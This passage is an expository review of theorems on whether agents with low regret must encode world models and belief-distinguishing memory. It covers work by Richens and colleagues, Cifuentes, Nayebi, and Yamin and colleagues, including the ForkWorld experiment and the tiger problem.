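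This works even in a world where every state looks the same. The robot may never know where it is or whether it has achieved its goal, but it still has to know how often the door opens to place the right bet. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that it depends heavily on the form of the goals. If the goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, optimal policies wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those probabilities from the policies. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false, because the robot would then have a reason to find the door quickly.

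Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore describes this as a result about "fully observed goals". Whoever sets the goals and judges success can see the states, even though the agent can't. A simulator can set and judge such goals during training, but a user who sees only what the agent sees can't.

The argument fails when success depends on what the agent can observe. Nayebi explains that the chance of winning a bet is then an average over all the hidden states that fit the agent's observations. Suppose the robot is equally likely to face either of two identical-looking doors, one that opens on 10% of pushes and one that opens on 50%. Its best bet on a single push reflects a probability of 0.3, which is true of neither door. The robot could tell these two doors apart with more pushes, but two worlds with different hidden workings can look the same on every test up to a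 given length.

Cifuentes's extension doesn't bring the theorem closer to belief states, because the optimal wanderer ignores its observations after its first move. It needs the transition probabilities but not a running belief about where it is, so low regret on these goals can't establish step 4, that memory separates histories with different beliefs. Nayebi studies that question using bets on future observations and proves that low regret on these bets rules out some kinds of aliasing.

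### What the competence premise demands

Wentworth's theorem needed an optimal agent and a penalty on memory. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes a bound on regret instead of claiming that training reaches an optimum. It also specifies a list of goals, so it doesn't need the claim that the training tasks were varied enough, and training plays no part in the proof. It needs no premise about inductive bias or a penalty on memory, because its conclusion doesn't concern which histories share a memory state.

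The new premise is demanding in a different way: as stated, it covers every goal up to depth n, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. The proof needs far fewer goals, but they are unusual and amount to questions about probabilities. Harwood and colleagues object that this class of goals "feels unnatural". An agent that does well on ordinary tasks might never have practised anything like them.

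Cifuentes offers a partial answer by using goals with only two alternatives. For example, the robot could bet either that the door will open on the next push or that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. If each push has a 0.3 chance of opening the door, the robot should bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one opening, and on one opening over four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices show that the chance of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. These goals are much closer to decisions that a real agent might face, such as whether to keep trying a repair or call an engineer. The simpler algorithm in the 2025 experiment also used two-alternative goals.

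The regret bound is also hard to check on a real system. To calculate regret, a tester has to know the best achievable success rate, which depends on the transition probabilities that the theorem is supposed to reveal. The success rate alone gives a weaker guarantee, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a regret of at most 0.4. But a tester who watches a robot push a door a thousand times can estimate the transition probability directly by counting how often the door opens. The tester also has to supply the list of states used to define the goals, so the method can't reveal that an agent divides up the world in a way nobody has thought of.

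The bound breaks if the agent always fails on even one goal, as happened in the 2025 experiment. Nayebi has since proved a version for fully observed worlds that requires only low average regret. This is an improvement, but the average must still be over the diagnostic goals rather than the tasks the agent usually performs.

Real environments also violate the assumptions about the world. If a push can break the hinge beyond repair, the robot can't get back to a working door and may never complete the thousand pushes. The same problem arises for an agent that can delete files or spend money it can't recover.

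Richens and colleagues expect agents to achieve low regret on long goals only where they can feasibly learn how their environment works. They think agents in open-ended settings will have to keep learning as they go. If so, the theorem may not apply to the systems that people most want to understand. Recovering a world model from an agent's choices can also miss some of what the agent knows. A robot might know accurately how often a door opens but plan so badly that its choices don't reflect this. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe of the agent's activations might find this hidden knowledge.

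## Proving that low regret rules out memory that merges different predictions

Nayebi notes that the classical results show only how to build a good controller out of belief states. His paper at an August 2026 conference on uncertainty in AI sets out to prove that an agent that does well enough on certain tasks must have a memory that distinguishes certain histories. This is a version of step 4.

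He assumes low average regret, whereas Wentworth assumed exact optimality, and he allows agents that choose at random. Unlike the goals used by Richens and colleagues and by Cifuentes, his goals refer to what the agent will observe and never to the hidden state.

### Bets on future observations

A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event, which is a set of observation sequences that count as success. In the tiger problem, one test is "listen once and hear a growl on the left". The probability of a test after a history is the chance that the event happens if the agent carries out the actions. After one growl on the left, the example test has probability 0.745, the chance that a second growl agrees with the first. The test's margin, m, is the distance between this probability and one half, here 0.245.

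In each test, the agent bets by answering "yes" or "no", the test's actions are carried out, and the agent wins if its answer was right. The answer has no effect on the world. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best chance possible for a bettor with the same history. So an agent that has heard a single growl isn't penalized for not knowing where the tiger is.

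Tests come from research in the early 2000s on predictive-state representations, which describe a situation by a list of test probabilities instead of a distribution over hidden states. Nayebi uses the term "predictive world model" for any internal mechanism that suffices to determine or approximate these probabilities, such as the belief state. Two different beliefs can give every test the same probability, as when they belong to the same causal state. An agent could then do equally well on any bet about observations without distinguishing them.

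### What a wrong bet costs

Suppose a test has probability ½ + m, so "yes" is the better bet, and the agent says "no" with probability w. It wins with probability

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best possible chance is ½ + m, so the regret δ is the shortfall, 2mw, divided by ½ + m:

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

The same formula holds when "no" is the better bet. At a margin of 0.25, the factor 4m/(1 + 2m) is two thirds. For example, an agent that says "no" 30% of the time to an event with probability 0.75 wins 60% of its bets instead of 75%. Its regret is 1 − 0.60/0.75 = 0.2, which is two thirds of 0.3.

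The factor rises with the margin, so on any test with a margin of at least 0.25 the regret is at least two thirds of w. Suppose an agent's regret averages 0.02 over a mix of histories and tests, and half the mix has a margin that large. Regret can't be negative, so it averages at most 0.04 over this informative half. Dividing by two thirds gives 0.06, so on average the agent puts at most 6% of its weight on the wrong side of the informative bets.

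The bound is weak for tests close to even odds. At a margin of 0.01 the factor is about 0.04, so an agent could answer every such test wrongly with a regret of only 4%. Nayebi also requires the mix to include some events that are clearly likely and some that are clearly unlikely. Otherwise an agent that always says "yes" might do very well without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, like the heating controller that stays at "off".

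This first result gives little insight into world models. It amounts to the claim that an agent with low regret on questions about the future gets most of the clear ones right, with "model" meaning whatever makes that possible.

### One memory state, two opposite bets

Suppose the agent's bets depend on its history only through a memory state M. Take two histories with the same latest observation, so the agent can tell them apart only by memory. Suppose also that some test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other, so the two histories call for opposite bets.

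If both histories leave the agent in the same memory state, it says "yes" to this test with the same probability q after each. Its weight on the wrong bet is 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. The two add up to one whatever q is, so changing q only moves the error from one history to the other. By the regret formula, the agent's average regret over the two histories is at least

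2γ / (1 + 2γ)

on that test, which is one third when γ is 0.25.

To cover a range of cases, Nayebi draws a pair of histories and a test at random. Let A be the probability that the memory merges the pair and the test calls for opposite bets with margin γ. Average regret is then at least A times the expression above. If an agent's average regret is 0.02 and γ is 0.25, A is therefore at most 0.06.

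This limit covers pairs and tests together, so it is weak for distinctions that few tests probe. If only 5% of the tests separate any pair, A can't exceed 0.05 even for an agent that merges every pair, and a regret of 0.02 rules out nothing. Wentworth's theorem had the same problem when the agent could be slightly short of optimal and a ticket price came up only once in a hundred offers.

The choice of tests matters as much as their frequency. In the tiger problem, the record "left, left" gives a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, and the record "right, left" gives 0.5. The next growl comes from the left with probability 0.83 after the first record and 0.5 after the second. Merging the records causes no regret on this test, because both answers are equally good at 0.5. But "the next two growls both come from the left" has probability 0.70 after the first record and 0.37 after the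 second. The best answers are now opposite, so an agent that merges the records has an average regret of at least 0.20 on this test.

Finer distinctions still improve performance by almost nothing, as with random ticket prices. For example, leads of two and three growls give beliefs of 0.970 and 0.995. Every test probability here is an average of its values for the two positions of the tiger, weighted by the belief, so it can't differ between two records by more than the belief does. Even the best-chosen test can therefore put the two probabilities only about 0.012 on either side of one half. Merging the two leads loses at most 2.4% on that test and usually nothing on the others.

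### The same answers in two different worlds

An agent can get every bet right without knowing the probabilities. Nayebi proves this with a small example. The first observation is blank. After that, the agent sees 0 forever with probability r, or 1 forever otherwise, whatever it does. In one version of this world r is 0.6, and in another it is 0.9. Only two sequences are possible in either version, so there are only four kinds of event to bet on.

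| Event includes | Probability if r = 0.6 | Probability if r = 0.9 | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "all 0" and "all 1" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "All 0" only | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| "All 1" only | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

The best answers are the same in both worlds, so a perfect bettor's answers don't show which world it is in. Perfect answers also don't guarantee that an agent remembers what it has seen. If an early hint raised the probability of "all 0" from 0.6 to 0.9 within a single world, an agent could forget the hint immediately and still answer every later test perfectly.

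The remedy is to vary the terms of the bet, as the ticket prices did in Wentworth's setting. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery that wins with a known probability. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For an event with probability 0.6, the best agent prefers the event to six of the lotteries, and for an event with probability 0.9 it prefers the event to nine. The share of lotteries it passes up is an estimate p̂ of the probability p. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, Nayebi proves that

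average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²)

With one lottery and no regret, the right-hand side is 1/4, which allows an error of 0.5. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

This guarantee weakens quickly as regret increases. At a regret of 0.02, the bound on the typical error is 0.21 with ten lotteries, and adding more lowers it only to 0.20. Small misjudgements again add little regret: an error of e in a probability adds about e²/2 on average over the lotteries. To guarantee a typical error of 0.05, a tester would need to show that average regret is only about 0.001.

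Nayebi takes the recovery one stage further for worlds where the probabilities of a few core tests carry all the information, and where a fixed linear formula for each action and observation updates those probabilities, up to a rescaling. The tiger problem is such a world, with two core tests. Low regret on lotteries for the core tests, and for the same tests one step later, lets an outsider estimate the update formulas themselves, which play the part of T and O in the belief update. For the tiger problem, the theorem's conditions give a guarantee only when average regret is below about 0.45%. Nayebi expects the method to suit restricted settings that a tester can reset and run again.

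Some things cannot be known even from exact probabilities. Suppose a lamp is on half the time whether or not somebody presses a button. In one world the button does nothing, and in another it reverses whatever the lamp would have done. All predictions about pressing and not pressing are the same in both. But if nobody pressed the button and the lamp is on, a press would have left it on in the first world and turned it off in the second. Nayebi gives an example of this form as his reason for claiming only that his estimates capture the effects of actions, and not what would have happened if a different action had been taken.

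### Measuring regret on a trained system

These theorems, like the one by Richens and colleagues, are attractive for the argument about trained AI because they start from performance and need no premise about training. A tester can therefore try to check step 2 by measurement.

Regret must be measured on the theorem's own tests, though. A system's performance on its usual work counts as evidence only if that work includes confident, opposite bets after the histories in question. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can show that an agent must preserve distinctions its goals never test.

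As in the sticky door example, the tester has to know the best possible score. If every event has a probability of 0.75 or 0.25, the best agent wins 75% of its bets, and an agent that wins 73.5% has a regret of 0.02. If the events were perfectly predictable from the history, an agent that won 73.5% would have a regret of 0.265.

Averages are at least a more realistic premise than a bound that holds on every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, study agents that see the full state and choose deterministically from the state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate short of 100% there is some goal, possibly a very long one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. So they certify an agent one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition's probability P. If the agent's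 regret on those goals is at most δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the depth of the goals. For the sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3, a depth of 100 and a regret of 0.01 bring this to about 0.007. However, the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's answers against it. It can confirm that an agent knows something its tester already knows, which is useful before deployment, but it can't discover a fact about the world from the agent.

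Average regret has the opposite weakness, since an average of 0.02 is compatible with total failure on one test in fifty, possibly an important one.

### A fork with swapped controls

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) proves a parallel theorem using ordinary tasks in place of bets. The agent sees the full state but isn't told which of several versions of the world, or domains, it is in. Suppose two domains require different actions at the same state, every nearly optimal policy passes through that state, and the wrong action reduces performance by at least a fixed amount. Then an agent that is close enough to optimal in every domain and on every goal must arrive at that state with different distributions of memory states in the two domains. The paper doesn't cite Nayebi, but both proofs rely on the fact that one memory state can't produce two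 incompatible actions.

They tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The goal specifies which arm the agent should finish in. In one domain the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The researchers trained each kind of agent eight times by Q-learning, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from the agent's activations at the fork.

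| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on return visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Last three steps kept as a raw record | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but told the domain | 1.00 | not reported |

The agents with memory clearly learn to tell the domains apart, and the agent without memory does worse than it would by always choosing one arm. With eight runs each, the differences among the three agents with memory are within the noise. A recurrent agent that was told the domain also scored only 0.78, so the recurrent agents fall short partly because they are hard to train.

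The theorem doesn't guarantee the separation between memories that ForkWorld agents show on return visits to the fork. It applies to the first arrival, because an agent that is close to optimal doesn't need to come back. At that point the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the domains, and the classifier is at chance (0.48) for every agent that wasn't told the domain. No agent without the label can therefore have regret low enough for the theorem to force a difference between the memories. Yamin and colleagues measure regret against an agent that knows the domain, so some of that regret is unavoidable for an agent that doesn't.

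*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) separates the regret that remains for any agent limited to the same observations from the extra regret that comes from using them badly. The first kind is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in every state that the history leaves possible, and it is positive when the optimal actions conflict and choosing the wrong one leads to a worse outcome. Nayebi's regret contains only the second kind because it compares the agent with the best bettor on the same history, so an agent can satisfy his premise.

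### Full transcripts and minimal memories

An agent that stores its entire history meets the requirements of the memory theorem, because it merges nothing. In ForkWorld, a raw record of three steps worked at least as well as a learned memory. So the theorem supports step 4, for the pairs and tests it covers, but not step 5, that memory merges histories with the same belief.

Language-model agents often keep notes outside the model. *Belief Memory* (2026), on the design of such notes, treats the external store as a tractable approximation of the belief state. Nayebi's theorem instead requires that everything the model reads before it acts, taken together, not merge histories that call for opposite confident bets on the tasks at hand. A plain log would meet this requirement, and if the model can still read its whole transcript, the theorem does not constrain the notes.

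To show that memory merges histories, Nayebi adds an assumption, much as Wentworth did. For a given history and a fixed margin γ, each test gets a verdict of "clearly yes", "clearly no" or "too close to call". The assumption is that memory is minimal, meaning that two histories with the same verdict on every test always share a memory state. The result also requires that whenever two histories differ in their verdicts, some test is "clearly yes" for one and "clearly no" for the other. Under these conditions, if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, their memories group histories in the same way and differ only in how the states are labelled.

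These conditions can conflict. Suppose γ is 0.1 and one test has probability 0.55 after one history and 0.45 after another. Both probabilities are "too close to call", so if the histories agree on all the other tests, a minimal memory merges them. The memory then loses about 9% on that test, so its regret can't vanish. The result therefore holds only when merged histories never have probabilities on opposite sides of one half for the same test. Verdicts can also differ when a test is "clearly yes" after one history and "too close to call" after the other. That test doesn't provide opposite bets, so another test has to provide them.

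Even when all the assumptions hold, the grouping is coarser than the belief. At a margin of 0.1, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 both count as "clearly yes".

Nayebi connects the result to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable AI models converge on a shared representation of reality, and to findings that networks trained on more general tasks resemble brain areas more closely. The link is loose, because those comparisons concern the geometry of activations, and relabelling can scramble any geometry. Under the theorem, the tiger counter and its copy with nodes labelled A to E would count as fully convergent. Neither this theorem nor the others in the paper support step 6.

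### "Inevitable structural consequences"

In his discussion, Nayebi predicts that organizational regularities will emerge across architectures as AI systems become more capable. He lists belief-like predictive state, modular specialization, persistent internal state and "affective-like regime tracking", and calls them "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". The theorems support a narrower claim about competence on specified tests, not competence in general. Elsewhere the paper also describes necessity as relative to the task and shows how different families of tests select for different structure. It reports no experiments on trained systems.

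If the tests fall into separate blocks, for instance half about the tiger and half about the coin, an agent with low average regret must remember what each block requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. With a regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, the chance of a harmful merger in either block is at most 0.12. The proof rules out neglecting a block, but it doesn't require separate storage, since one number that encodes both counts would satisfy the bound as well as two separate stores would.

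Nayebi writes in the abstract that task mixtures force "persistent regime-tracking variables resembling functional primitives of emotion". A regime is a hidden condition that can reverse the best bet on the same test. The corollary assumes that the best bet on a test reverses only between histories from different regimes. It then follows in one line from the memory theorem that low regret forces memory to register the difference.

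The day of the week fits this definition, although it is not a mood. If a shop closes at weekends, the best bet on whether its door will open at noon reverses on Saturday, so an agent with low regret on that bet must retain some evidence of what day it is. Nayebi compares regime variables to the modulators that emotion researchers study, which influence behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks. But the corollary covers only one bet at one moment. A system could satisfy it by working out the day from its transcript each time somebody asks, with no lasting variable and no effect on attention or learning. Nayebi says his claim is about functional organization, not feeling, and he makes no claims about consciousness. The analogy still needs evidence that some regime variable in a trained system persists and has broad effects, which a regret bound can't provide.
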